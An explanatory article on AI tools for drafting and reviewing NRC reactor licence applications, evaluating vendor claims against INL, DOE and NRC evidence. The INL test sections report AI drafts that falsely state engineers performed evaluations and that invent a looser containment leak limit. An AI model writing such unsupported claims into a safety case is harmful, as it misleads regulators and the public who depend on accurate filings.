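# AI tools for speeding up reactor licensing at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

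## How a reactor is licensed, and what AI was promised to do

A company that wants to build or run a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear power. The process takes years, and the documents run to thousands of pages. By 2023 Microsoft was trying generative AI on that paperwork, and other technology companies, US national laboratories and the NRC itself have since taken it up. The tools rely on large language models, AI systems that learn from text and write responses to written instructions. Developers and laboratories use them to draft applications, and NRC staff use them to help review applications. The people promoting AI for licensing have not always distinguished between these two uses.

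### From first meeting to final vote

Of the 94 power reactors now running in the US, 92 went through a two-step process in which the NRC first grants a construction permit and later an operating licence, according to *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* (Lutz and White, 2024), a guide from the nonprofit Nuclear Innovation Alliance. This process is called Part 50, after its place in the federal regulations. Part 52 lets a company apply for both approvals at once, and the NRC added a third route, Part 53, in March 2026. Much the same groups handle applications under Part 50 and Part 52.

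A company starts working with the NRC well before it files an application. The steps in the NRC's *Pre-application Process* include a letter of intent, a project number the agency uses to bill its hours, and a public kick-off meeting. The company can send white papers to get the staff's informal view of a difficult issue, or topical reports, which each ask the staff to approve one critical technical point in advance. About six months before filing, it can also show the staff its drafts and learn where the gaps are.

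The applicant then submits its application, which includes a safety analysis report, an environmental report and a statement of its finances, all written by the applicant. In the safety analysis report, it describes the plant and argues that the plant is safe. An applicant for a construction permit can submit a preliminary version of this report. NRC staff spend up to 30 days on an acceptance review, in which they check only whether the application has enough information for a detailed review to start. If it does, they place it on the public docket and announce the opportunity for a hearing.

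The slow part begins when staff engineers compare the safety analysis report with the regulations. Where they cannot reach a finding, they send a request for additional information (RAI), a formal written question that the applicant must answer on the record. *Processing Requests for Additional Information* (2021), an NRC staff instruction, requires every RAI to give the regulation at stake, the problem in the application and the information that would resolve it. Much of a reviewer's job is to ask what supports a plausible statement. In one of the instruction's model RAIs, a plant operator seeking a licence amendment had named eleven radioactive isotopes that it did not expect to find in the air of the fuel handling area. The reviewers could not see why some of them would be absent, given the contents of the spent fuel pool, and pointed out that high concentrations there could raise workers'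 radiation doses.

If the applicant fails to answer within 30 days, or another period the staff set, the NRC may deny the application. Staff can also audit calculations and test records that the applicant keeps outside the application. Audits often settle a question faster than letters, but the applicant must still put on the docket any information the staff need for their finding.

NRC staff write a safety evaluation, which gives their finding on whether the application meets the rules and their reasons for it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert panel, then reviews both the application and the staff's evaluation and reports to the five commissioners who head the agency. The staff also write the environmental review, drawing on the applicant's environmental report.

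The law then requires a hearing for every construction permit, even if nobody objects. In July 2024 the commissioners voted to drop the oral session and decide on written records, which the NRC expected to cut this step from about four months to eight weeks, according to Lutz and White. Opponents who can show that the project affects their interests may also bring specific objections before a licensing board, usually one lawyer and two technical judges. The commissioners vote last. A company that wins a construction permit later submits a final safety analysis report, which the staff evaluate before the plant may operate.

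### What the applicant has to prove

In NRC proceedings, the applicant ordinarily has the burden of proof, under a one-sentence regulation reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Burden of proof*. If evidence of a plant's safety is missing, the application stalls because the staff cannot make the finding the applicant needs. The staff do not have to show that the plant is dangerous.

The standard wording of the finding is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians*, a 1961 case about a construction permit, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the regulator must make a positive finding of adequate protection before it licenses a reactor to operate. At the construction stage, the Court accepted reasonable assurance that a plant of the general type proposed could run safely at the site, since the final design would be reviewed later. The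 standard does not demand perfection, and it leaves room for judgement about how much evidence is enough. The NRC tells its reviewers not to use RAIs to pursue "zero risk".

If AI drafts a safety analysis report well, the evidence is easier to find and check, but the report cannot replace a test that nobody has run.

### Why speed became the aim

The best-known example of the cost of licensing is NuScale Power, an Oregon company that develops small modular reactors, which are compact plants assembled from factory-built units. NuScale applied for a design certification, which is NRC approval of a standard design that isn't tied to a site. When the staff finished their technical review in August 2020, the company said it had spent more than $500 million and 2 million labour hours (NuScale Power, 2020). The application ran to over 12,000 pages, and NuScale gave NRC auditors more than 2 million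 further pages of supporting material.

The $500 million covered more than paperwork. NuScale says the money and the hours went to "develop the information needed" for the application, and most of the content of a safety analysis report comes from design work, testing and calculation. The company gave no separate figure for writing.

The main difficulties in the review came from unfinished design and testing rather than from writing. The NRC staff met their 42-month schedule, but *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022) describes what went badly. NuScale had filed before it finished the required piping design. It was also still testing a novel valve system for emergency core cooling during the review, and the tests led to numerous design changes. The staff tracked 29 especially hard issues of this sort. NuScale had asked for 60 days to answer each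 RAI, twice what the NRC proposed, and met that goal about 70% of the time for the main application. Many of the late answers concerned the same hard issues. The staff also faulted themselves for sending RAIs where an audit would have worked better, and for not focusing their hours enough on the parts of the design that mattered most for risk. Faster drafting might have helped with some of the late answers, but it would have done very little to resolve the problems with the valve.

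The review of NuScale's second design went better. The NRC accepted the application in July 2023 and approved the design about 22 months later, in May 2025, ahead of schedule (NRC, 2025). The reactor was based in part on one the staff already knew.

Congress wanted more than incremental improvement when it passed the ADVANCE Act of 2024 with large majorities from both parties. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) traces the Act's effects on the NRC. The Act widened the agency's power to hire staff directly and authorised grants towards licensing costs. It also cut fees for advanced reactor applicants, to $148 per staff hour in fiscal year 2025, less than half the usual rate. Finally, it required the NRC to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the safe use of nuclear energy. The agency adopted a new mission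 statement in January 2025, which includes the phrase "efficient and reliable licensing".

President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, which he signed on 23 May 2025. He told the NRC to set fixed deadlines in place of its nonbinding schedules. For an application to construct and operate a new reactor of any type, the text of the White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* allows no more than 18 months to a final decision, counting from the first required step in the regulatory process. The law firm summary in Winston & Strawn's *Reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* adds a 12-month limit for decisions on keeping an existing reactor running, and notes that the clock stops only when the applicant is at fault. The order enforces the deadlines through money: it caps the hourly fees that the NRC can recover. (The order also contains a separate 18-month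 period, for rewriting the agency's regulations.)

Neither NuScale review would have met an 18-month limit, though both covered only a design, not a plant at a particular site. People disagree about whether such deadlines weaken the regulator, but the deadlines gave vendors of AI tools a selling point.

One of the new rules, which the NRC announced in October 2026, lets commercial applicants support their case with analyses and test data from demonstration reactors of the Department of Energy (DOE) or the Department of War (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test*, 2026). Applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements, and they must identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. DOE authorises its own reactors based on a documented safety analysis, its counterpart to the safety analysis report.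 NRC applications may therefore include more material first written for DOE, and applicants will have to show that it fits the new plant.

### Promises about writing applications

The Microsoft tool at the centre of most announcements grew out of a campaign to replace coal plants with reactors. According to Microsoft's *Generative AI for Permitting*, about 50 people from the nuclear industry met with Terra Praxis, a nonprofit that promotes the conversion of coal plants, at Microsoft's Dublin offices in June 2022 and singled out permitting as a bottleneck. Microsoft staff first tried ordinary software, but found the problem intractable and turned to generative AI.

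By late 2023 the two organisations were training a model on licensing documents. Eric Ingersoll, co-head of Terra Praxis, said the model would learn from highly structured documents to produce another "almost identical to previous documents", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft trains generative AI to handle nuclear SMR regulatory process*. He added that it was not hallucinating, or presenting false or unsupported statements as fact. He also believed AI could cut the human hours behind an approval by 90%, as The Decoder's *Microsoft uses AI to speed up small nuclear reactor approvals* reported. On another occasion, reported by World Energy, he spoke of accelerating "the licensing process by more than 90%". A 90% cut would reduce NuScale's 42 months to about four. This is a much larger claim than the one about human hours, because the licensing process includes the regulator's review.

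Microsoft presented its AI licensing tool to the NRC on 17 September 2024, at a public workshop with around 430 participants, according to Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*. In her slides, *Microsoft AI for Nuclear Licensing*, Babayan called licensing the biggest bottleneck for new projects, at "10 years and $100M". She described a system "trained on historic NRC licensing data" that would also use a site's flood and earthquake history. A user could ask for a full environmental review and receive a draft for people to refine. Babayan promised that the tool would "greatly reduce" the cost and time of compiling an application, but gave no percentage.

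Terra Praxis (2024) made a bolder claim two months later. It put the usual cost of an application for an early site permit, which approves a location before anyone chooses a reactor, at $25 million to $40 million. It announced that Microsoft's AI could cut the time to produce early drafts "potentially from years to hours or days". In the same release, its other co-head, Kirsty Gogan, described the tool as eliminating years of work and tens of millions of dollars, without the "potentially". Faster drafting does not necessarily save that much, because the application needs seismic, geologic and weather data, population projections and an evaluation of alternative sites. A language model can arrange this material quickly, but only once somebody has it.

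The next announcements came in July 2025, two months after the executive order. Idaho National Laboratory (INL, 2025), a DOE laboratory, announced on 16 July that it would use Microsoft's tool to generate engineering and safety analysis reports, with DOE funding. INL said the tool assembles documents for people to verify and does not perform analyses. One INL manager called the work "early research to evaluate the applicability of generative AI" in licensing, while another described it as accelerating the deployment of reactors.

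Scott Ferrara of INL suggested perhaps the most concrete use in an interview carried by the Cyprus Mail. Operators who want a power uprate, a licence amendment that lets an existing reactor run at higher power, could draw on data from about 82 earlier uprates. With so many precedents, this is a sensible place to start. But INL also suggested that the tool could be especially useful for advanced reactors because their fuels, coolants and designs differ from what the NRC usually reviews. That is hard to reconcile with Ingersoll's reason for trusting the method, since old applications can contribute less to a new reactor's safety case the less it resembles the old ones.

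Two other deals from that month are often listed with these. Westinghouse, which designs the AP1000 reactor, was combining its own AI tools, built on proprietary data, with Google's cloud services. Axios' *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear-AI script* gives the aim as making construction an "efficient, repeatable process", so the promise was mainly about building reactors. INL also had plans with Amazon, which Nuclear News' *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (2025) grouped with the laboratories' other efforts to get designs through NRC licensing or DOE's reactor pilot programme.

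Microsoft's Lacich finally gave the NRC a figure at the agency's September 2025 workshop. In *AI For Permitting*, she wrote that the tool "is positioned to save 25% - 75%" of the cost of compiling new permitting documents. She put the figure under the heading "Benefits estimate" and cited no measurement. Elsewhere, Microsoft gives the same range for "productivity gains in permitting workflows", again without citing a study.

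A gain in productivity is not the same as a saving in labour costs. If productivity means output per hour, a 25% gain cuts the hours for a given document by 20%, and a 75% gain cuts them by about 43%. To save 75% of labour costs, a team would have to become four times as productive. Because the same range of 25% to 75% is given for both quantities, it does not look like the result of a careful measurement.

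The range also fits awkwardly with Microsoft's other claim, that a first draft which once took months or years now takes five minutes. If that is right and the total saving can be as low as 25%, then as much as three quarters of the cost of compiling a document must come from work other than the first draft. Compiling is also only part of the total cost. If it had made up a tenth of NuScale's $500 million, a figure chosen purely for illustration, Microsoft's range would mean a saving of $12.5 million to $37.5 million, or 2.5% to 7.5% of the total.

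INL's half of the same slide deck is more modest. It lists pilot projects, including a preliminary documented safety analysis for a microreactor test site and the licence renewal of a small university reactor. INL's specialists would ask the kind of questions a regulator asks and "quantify error rates". So in September 2025, INL still had to measure the tool's errors, although a savings range had already been presented.

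In 2026 Microsoft wrote that Aalo Atomics, a reactor developer, had reduced its permitting process by 92% with the tool and was saving an estimated $80 million a year. That reduction is well above the top of the range shown to the NRC a year earlier, if "permitting" means preparing documents. The term could also include waiting for a regulator, in which case a drafting tool could not account for the whole reduction.

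### Promises about reviewing them

Far fewer of the early promises concerned review, and they were vaguer. Ingersoll thought AI could help check applications as well as write them. Microsoft's developers built a feature that compares a draft with the regulations and flags missing information before the applicant submits it. Lacich said this could also help regulators identify gaps sooner. The feature resembles the NRC's acceptance review and could plausibly save a round of letters. A completeness check would also have flagged missing information about NuScale's piping. It is harder to judge whether a completed analysis is correct.

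Idaho National Laboratory's July 2025 release blurred the distinction between preparing an application and reviewing one. It described a tool that writes documents for applicants, then said the tool "will help streamline and accelerate the review process". The tool might do so if the documents arrive complete and consistent. But nothing else in the announcement concerned the NRC's reviewers, and an applicant who can produce more pages in less time may also give them more to read.

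A week later, Oak Ridge National Laboratory (another DOE site) and the start-up Atomic Canyon, whose model draws on more than 50 million pages of NRC documents, made the clearest promise about review. Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* quotes their plan to combine detailed simulations of reactor designs with AI that would "automate aspects of the review process". Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, linked the plan to the 18-month limit, arguing that the NRC and the industry would need a lot of help to meet it. Stephen Streiffer, Oak Ridge's director, said that people would still perform the final validation, and that AI would help both the regulator and the plant builder make sure there were "no gaps in the safety analysis". Neither estimated how much time it would save. By September 2025, the NRC also planned to use AI in acceptance reviews and licensing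 during 2026.

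## How AI drafts licensing documents, and how good the drafts are

In February 2026, INL published a detailed test of Microsoft's drafting tool, *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used the tool to write the opening chapter of a preliminary documented safety analysis for a hypothetical plant, a generic gas-cooled reactor inside DOME, an INL facility for testing reactors of up to 20 megawatts of heat. The National Reactor Innovation Center (NRIC), a DOE programme based at INL, designed the reactor and sponsored the work.

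### From template to draft

The user starts by giving the tool an outline. INL took its outline from guidance by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, and wrote a prompt for each section that specified the expected content and the sources to use. The team then uploaded the engineering documents, including calculations, hazard evaluations, and design descriptions of the containment building and the reactor's cooling system.

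The software splits these files into chunks. INL's baseline was 1,200 tokens per chunk, or roughly 900 words (a token is a word or part of one). Neighbouring chunks shared 180 tokens so that a definition near a boundary would not get lost. A separate AI system, called an embedding model, converts each chunk into a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

To write a section, the tool converts the request into a list of numbers too and looks for the closest chunks. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means the passages have little in common. Under INL's baseline settings, the tool used only chunks with a relevance of at least 80%, took no more than four from any one document, and added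 some neighbouring text for context.

The language model receives these chunks along with the prompt and writes from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In Microsoft's tool, an orchestrator assigns tasks to software agents that research, write and review. INL also connected the tool to NRIC's project database so the research agent could look up design requirements directly. Finally, people edit the draft by hand or through a chat assistant.

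INL tested GPT-4o, an off-the-shelf OpenAI model from May 2024, and the reference files INL lists include no past licence applications. *Microsoft, US National Lab Tap AI to Speed Up Nuclear Power Permitting* (Nellis, 2025), a Reuters story, instead described systems "trained on a huge trove of successful historical applications", much as Babayan had told the NRC. Lacich's slides came closer to what INL tested, describing repeated calls to a model "using previous permitting data" and data from the project.

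A draft is easier to check when the model retrieves source documents than when it is trained on them. Training changes the model itself, and nobody can reliably trace a sentence from a trained model back to a page in the training data. With retrieval, a reviewer can open the source passage, and an engineer can correct a design value by replacing a file. The quality of the draft then depends heavily on the files and the search. If the search misses relevant information, the model either leaves a gap or fills it from its general training, which covers other reactors.

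### What INL found

INL first compared Microsoft's tool with two ordinary chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. All three drafted the same section, on the facility's major structures, using the same prompt format. INL scored each from 1 to 5, where 3 meets minimum expectations.

| | Microsoft's tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
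| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

One section is a very small sample, and the comparison reflects the age of the models more than Microsoft's software. Only the GPT-4 series was approved for writing on the government cloud that INL used, while the chatbots ran on models 19 and 21 months newer. Sinha Roy and colleagues saw GPT-4o as the tool's main limitation. They still preferred the tool's workflow in several respects, because it can search a whole project's documents, keep a draft between sessions and let several people work on it at once.

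The clearest error concerned the containment, the sealed structure that holds in radioactive material after an accident. The design document allows it to leak at most 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a pressure of 10 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). Both chatbots reproduced this limit, but Microsoft's tool wrote 10,500, a number no source document supported. The error loosens a safety limit, so a containment that leaked 8,000 cubic centimetres per second would pass when it should fail. An editor would probably catch the error only by opening the source, because the units and pressure are right and the sentence reads normally.

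Even the perfect scores deserve some caution. INL praised Claude's description of the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when instruments detect trouble. The passage INL quoted gives "2-out-of-4" voting logic, in which two of four channels must agree, but then describes three channels. The mismatch may come from the unfinished design documents, but an NRC reviewer would likely ask about it.

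Nuclear safety analysts then read the whole chapter that Microsoft's tool had produced and found safety systems that belong to other reactors. One was a chemical shim, which controls a reactor with boric acid dissolved in its cooling water. Another was an emergency core cooling system like those in water-cooled plants. NRIC's design relies on neither, and its gas-cooled core has no water to dissolve the acid in. A safety analysis with these errors would include protection that the plant does not have. The draft also gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, 30 times what DOME can hold.

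The analysts had many smaller complaints. The text was wordy and repetitive, and it often described what a section should contain instead of supplying it. The finished chapter had few numbers, and it still contained leftover instructions and fragments of conversation between the software agents.

Some of these faults have ordinary explanations. The design was incomplete, so several reactor physics values did not exist yet. The embedding model could not read tables or figures, which contained many of the parameters. The feature that checks sections against one another did not work in the pre-release version. Better software can fix these faults. The borrowed safety systems are more worrying, because the model described systems from another kind of reactor even though it had documents for the correct one.

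INL also varied the retrieval settings for the section on major structures. Chunks of 600 tokens gave the densest technical detail, while chunks of 2,400 led the tool to repeat its passage on the reactor building almost word for word. With the relevance threshold at 20%, the draft included plausible features, such as decontamination facilities, with no clear basis in the files. At 100%, it omitted real details such as the wind and snow loads. No setting was best at everything. INL reports repeat runs for only one of the five settings it varied, and the same prompt can produce different text each time, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

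### The 50% estimate

The analysts estimated that starting from the AI's chapter could save about 50% of the time needed to write a documented safety analysis by hand. INL reports no timings for either method or for correcting the draft. The chapter was also a general description of the plant, so the savings may not carry over to the hazard and accident analyses. Still, the analysts do this work and made their estimate after seeing the errors. Sinha Roy and colleagues go on to call the reduction "demonstrated", but it is only a reasonable guess about a first draft.

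INL had planned a stricter test. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025) proposed that independent experts score the draft on a checklist that included time to completion. The experts would also compare the draft with DOME's DOE-approved analysis, and DOE staff would then conduct a mock review. The February case study reports neither a timed comparison nor a mock review. It had no benchmark because the team used a new template, while the approved analysis followed an older one. It also did not produce the error rates that INL had told the NRC it would quantify.

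Microsoft's government cloud was due to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 on 31 March 2026. INL expected better drafts from the newer model but does not appear to have published a retest. In May, the National Reactor Innovation Center's *Day 1 Presentations* (2026) repeated the 50% figure under "Results" and listed access to a new model as a next step. NRIC plans to use the tool on LOTUS, another reactor test bed, which would be a good opportunity to time the work.

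### The Everstar test

The Department of Energy (2026) announced a second test in March. Gordian, a tool from the start-up Everstar, produced 208 pages of an NRC application in one day. DOE said a team typically needs four to six weeks. The task was to convert a preliminary DOE safety analysis for NRIC's generic gas-cooled reactor into the NRC's format. The October 2026 rule on DOE test data may make such conversions more common.

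Gordian also uses retrieval. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), Gordian drew on three safety analyses by human experts and wrote only chapter 5 of the application. Experts also wrote "skill modules", which are instructions on what each section required, how it related to the regulations and when to cite a source. Gordian's task was easier than INL's because much of the argument already existed in prose.

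The one day covers generating the chapter, and DOE gave no figure for the time spent preparing the instructions or checking and correcting the result. It also did not have a team write the same chapter for comparison. One expert checked the output for accuracy, gaps, consistency and structure. A DOE spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert found it consistent with a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first version that others will revise.

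The same spokesperson said the tool needed to get better at distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. A safety limit is a boundary the plant must not cross, and the plant normally runs in an operating range that leaves a margin before that limit. A draft that presents the limit as the normal range omits that margin. The spokesperson's comment is hard to reconcile with DOE's description of Gordian's output as "computed and verified, not inferred".

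DOE published no score for Gordian's performance. It was still developing a rubric to grade the tool and a software agent to check drafts against NRC guidance. INL had also found no objective standard for AI-written nuclear documents when it ran its own test. In July, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) proposed a framework for evaluating language models in nuclear applications.

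DOE's announcement also said a recent NRIC study showed AI's potential to cut both drafting time and regulatory review cycles "by as much as 50 percent". DOE did not name the study, but the announcement's wording almost exactly matches the summary of the 2025 test plan by Sinha Roy and colleagues, which INL had reissued eight days earlier. That plan reports no measurements, and it attributes the potential saving to NRIC's whole system for linking design data to safety documents, of which AI drafting is one part. The February case study did not involve a regulator's review, so the claim about review cycles is untested.

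### Drafting licence amendments

Power uprates ought to be easier for AI because there are many precedents. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025) counted 172 approved uprates, about twice the number Ferrara had mentioned. But they had only eight recent applications as useful precedents for the type of small uprate they studied, which relies on more precise power measurements.

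The INL team tried to recreate an NRC-approved application for a 1.7% uprate at the Farley nuclear plant. They used several small models and AiVA, INL's in-house assistant based on GPT-4o. They trained one of the small models further on the NRC's public document database.

The retrieval systems failed in four ways. Sometimes the search returned the wrong document. In other cases the model repeated a mistake in the source, ignored the retrieved text and answered from its general training, or hallucinated. For example, one model expanded "MSLB" (main steam-line break) as "Minor Stationary Leak".

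To test the models' knowledge more broadly, the team had one language model write 450 questions from the real application and another grade the answers from 0 to 100. AiVA scored highest, averaging 58.7 without retrieval. Retrieval lowered its average to 52.7 or 46.3, depending on the search method, but raised the weakest model's score.

The team then had the models draft the application's main technical attachment, which has about 82 sections and runs to 144 pages in the original. Showing a model the matching sections from other plants brought its drafts closer to the real text. For AiVA, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.264 to 0.392. Retrieval from Farley's own documents made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence against retrieval than it looks, because cosine similarity mostly reflects whether the general language is right, and the plant-specific numbers that retrieval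 is supposed to supply barely affect the score.

A closer look at one section, on the mechanisms that move the control rods, showed errors in all three drafts. The correct coolant temperature was 541.1°F, but the draft without retrieval gave 554.2°F and the draft with retrieval gave 553.8°F. These two drafts also said that engineers had carried out evaluations that nobody had performed. That is arguably worse than a wrong number, because an applicant has to prove its case and the false claim appears where the evidence should be. The further-trained model copied another plant's section almost word for word and made the same kind of false claim, that engineers had reviewed the new design conditions.

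In February 2025, the team also asked more advanced models for the containment design pressure at six sites or units. One OpenAI research model got all six right and took about eight minutes per question, but it got the Braidwood plant wrong when the team added "in psig" to the question. Those models are old now, and INL's 2026 comparison suggests that newer ones make fewer factual errors. An uprate application also needs results from specialised engineering codes. Mapes and colleagues noted that the language models had no access to them, an obstacle that better writing would not remove.

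### Search tools

Atomic Canyon's products mainly help people find existing records. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes FERMI, a family of models that retrieves documents by meaning and keyword, and Neutron, the workbench plant staff use to search their own licensing and maintenance records. The Diablo Canyon plant in California was the first to install Neutron, in a deployment announced in 2024. In August 2026 the company launched NIVA, an assistant that answers questions using industry guidance and operating experience.

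The phrase "trained on NRC data" is accurate for FERMI, because Atomic Canyon trained it on the agency's documents. A search tool that only returns records carries less risk than a drafting tool, because the user can read the originals. An assistant that summarises those records can still hallucinate.

Specialised training does not guarantee better results. In the 450-question test by Mapes and colleagues, all three models scored lower with an open FERMI model than with a much older word-matching method. This was a single test of one version of FERMI. Atomic Canyon has since worked with INL on a benchmark for systems that retrieve from public nuclear documents, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*.

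## How the NRC uses AI in its reviews

NRC reviewers have an optional AI tool called SimplifAI, a chatbot the agency launched on an internal website in August 2025. It runs on an OpenAI model and bases its answers on NRC documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). The agency wrote its mission and its principles of good regulation into the tool so staff don't have to repeat them in every prompt.

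### SimplifAI on a power uprate

The most detailed public example is the review of power uprates, the kind of amendment INL tried to draft for the Farley plant. Nakanishi said in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, a talk at the agency's September 2025 workshop, that an uprate review covers about 120 technical areas and is shared among 17 technical branches. The NRC wants to finish each review in under 12 months. It has a large archive of earlier uprate applications, RAIs and safety evaluations.

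Staff reach the archive through "companions", versions of the chatbot that the NRC sets up for one job each. Each companion has a system message with its rules and goals, a curated set of documents, and prompts that the staff have already tried.

The project manager's companion uses the application and the plant's technical specifications, which are the operating limits in its licence. One sample prompt is for a one-page, plain-language summary covering the current licence, the proposed changes, the reasons for them and the date the applicant wants an answer. The companion also helps the project manager check whether the application has the required elements and prepare the acceptance memo and kick-off meeting. Nakanishi called these "routine, administrative tasks".

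SimplifAI also has a less clearly administrative job. The NRC uses a graded approach, in which staff examine some parts of an application more deeply than others. The manager can ask SimplifAI to apply the agency's written criteria to every numbered section, assign each section to one of three levels of review, and give the criterion behind each choice. The manager can check that criterion, but if they accept a level that is too light, the engineers will spend less time on the section and may miss an error. Nakanishi gave no figure for how often the tool's choices match an experienced reviewer's.

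The technical reviewer's companion was at an earlier stage. The NRC was testing the tool's prompts on current applications with the staff who review reactor and containment systems. The companion compares a new application with precedents and checks it against past RAIs. For instance, if the staff had to ask several earlier applicants for the same calculation, a reviewer can quickly see whether the new applicant has supplied it. It also extracts the relevant parts of the plant's licensing basis (the requirements and commitments that already apply to the plant) and provides templates for the technical evaluation.

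These comparisons will work best when the new application resembles the old ones, because a weakness that no earlier applicant had will not match any past RAI. Some past RAIs may also not be worth repeating, and Nakanishi's team was reconsidering which are still necessary.

By December 2025 the NRC was also piloting its internal generative AI tool, presumably SimplifAI, on an application for a new uranium enrichment plant. The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* page mentions the pilot but gives no results. It adds that staff use Microsoft Copilot Chat, a general-purpose assistant, to research precedents and compare documents during licensing reviews.

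The agency's public inventory of AI uses, however, lists Copilot under "routine administrative tasks and enhancing communications". The inventory has only four entries, but Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, told FedScoop in March 2026 that the agency had many more uses, which it had "rolled up", and that most were still pilots. The November 2026 version, *How We Are Using SI*, has the same four entries. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the agency now writes in place of "AI" because of a September 2026 executive order.) SimplifAI and Copilot are deployed, while a service for accessing several models and a test of ChatGPT and Gemini are not.

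### Who answers for what the AI writes

The NRC says that AI supports its staff and does not decide for them. *How We Are Using AI*, the January 2026 version of the NRC's inventory, states that AI is "not used as a substitute for professional judgment or legal interpretation". Nakanishi's slides also include a commitment to keep a "human in the loop".

Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in September 2025, described the NRC as still "developing policies and procedures" for governing AI. But the agency had issued rules of behaviour for generative AI that May, and it issued a plan for complying with White House policy in September, according to *The Inspector General’s Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025).

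That policy has a stricter category, "high-impact" AI, for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant legal, material or safety effects. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the policy as requiring agencies to assess and monitor such systems and keep people in charge of them. It is not clear whether the NRC puts SimplifAI in this category, and the public inventory has no column for it. Flanders wrote of "high-impact AI use cases", but he seems to have meant valuable ones, since he did not refer to the White House definition.

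The NRC probably does not class SimplifAI as high-impact, though the best available evidence is indirect. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from the White House budget office's file, counts 445 high-impact systems across the government and lists the agencies that have them. The NRC is not on the list, but the listed agencies account for only 443 of the 445 systems, so its absence doesn't quite settle the matter. As long as engineers make the safety finding themselves, the agency can argue that the tool is not a principal basis for it. This is easier to argue about a meeting summary than about the bins, which affect how much review a section gets.

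Section 50.9 of the NRC's regulations, an old rule that does not mention AI, requires the information that an applicant or licensee gives the agency to be complete and accurate in all material respects. The company is responsible for this whether a person or software wrote the text, so a utility that filed a false claim like the ones in INL's Farley drafts could not defend itself by blaming the software.

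Section 50.9 does not require an applicant to disclose that it used AI, and Flanders' plan does not address disclosure. Without a disclosure rule, a reviewer may not know when to look for errors typical of language models. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) describes an NRC working group that has been studying whether the existing rules leave gaps when companies use AI in regulated activities. The DOE team behind the Everstar test also wants a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing, Nuclear News reported.

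### Has AI cut months from reviews?

In June 2026 Sall, by then also deputy chief AI officer, said that AI was shortening the NRC's review timelines (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The claim matters because the tests of drafting tools did not measure the time a regulator takes.

NRC reviews have become faster. The NRC compares planned and actual schedules for six completed safety reviews, and all six finished early. The review of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming saved the most time, taking 18 months instead of the planned 27. The review of the second of two Kairos Power test reactors took 10 months instead of the planned 14.

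SimplifAI cannot explain most of these gains, because it launched only in August 2025. The NRC had approved NuScale's second design three months earlier, and had issued the permits for both Kairos reactors and a university research reactor in 2023 and 2024. The TerraPower review was finished by mid-December 2025, so SimplifAI existed for at most the last four and a half months of the 18-month review. Even if the staff used it heavily from the first day, it is hard to see how it could have saved nine months. The gains are also measured against the NRC's own planned schedules, so they would look larger if those schedules were cautious.

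Meanwhile, the agency had made many other changes. For the second Kairos reactor, it reused environmental information from the first. It adopted core review teams, started drafting safety evaluations earlier, and limited its independent expert panel's reviews to novel and noteworthy issues. It also began cutting its estimates of review time and hours by at least 15%, and it rewrote its schedules to meet the executive order's deadlines. According to NRC figures cited by Dave and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about AI, improvements made without it cut staff hours by 35% and schedules by 40% for licensing actions at operating reactors.

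AI may well have saved months on more recent work, most likely on uprates and licence renewals, which have many precedents. But Sall had said only three months earlier that most of the NRC's uses were pilots, and a review that used SimplifAI in 2026 also went through the new procedures. To separate the two effects, the NRC would have to compare the hours spent on similar reviews, with and without the tool, under the same procedures. This will get harder as the NRC overhauls its rules, which its chairman, Ho Nieh, expects to continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

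### Agents on both sides

The NRC uses SimplifAI, and applicants use drafting tools. In June 2026, Dave and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory (another DOE site) and INL proposed connecting the two sides through AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. The NRC's agents and the applicant's agents would exchange technical questions directly.

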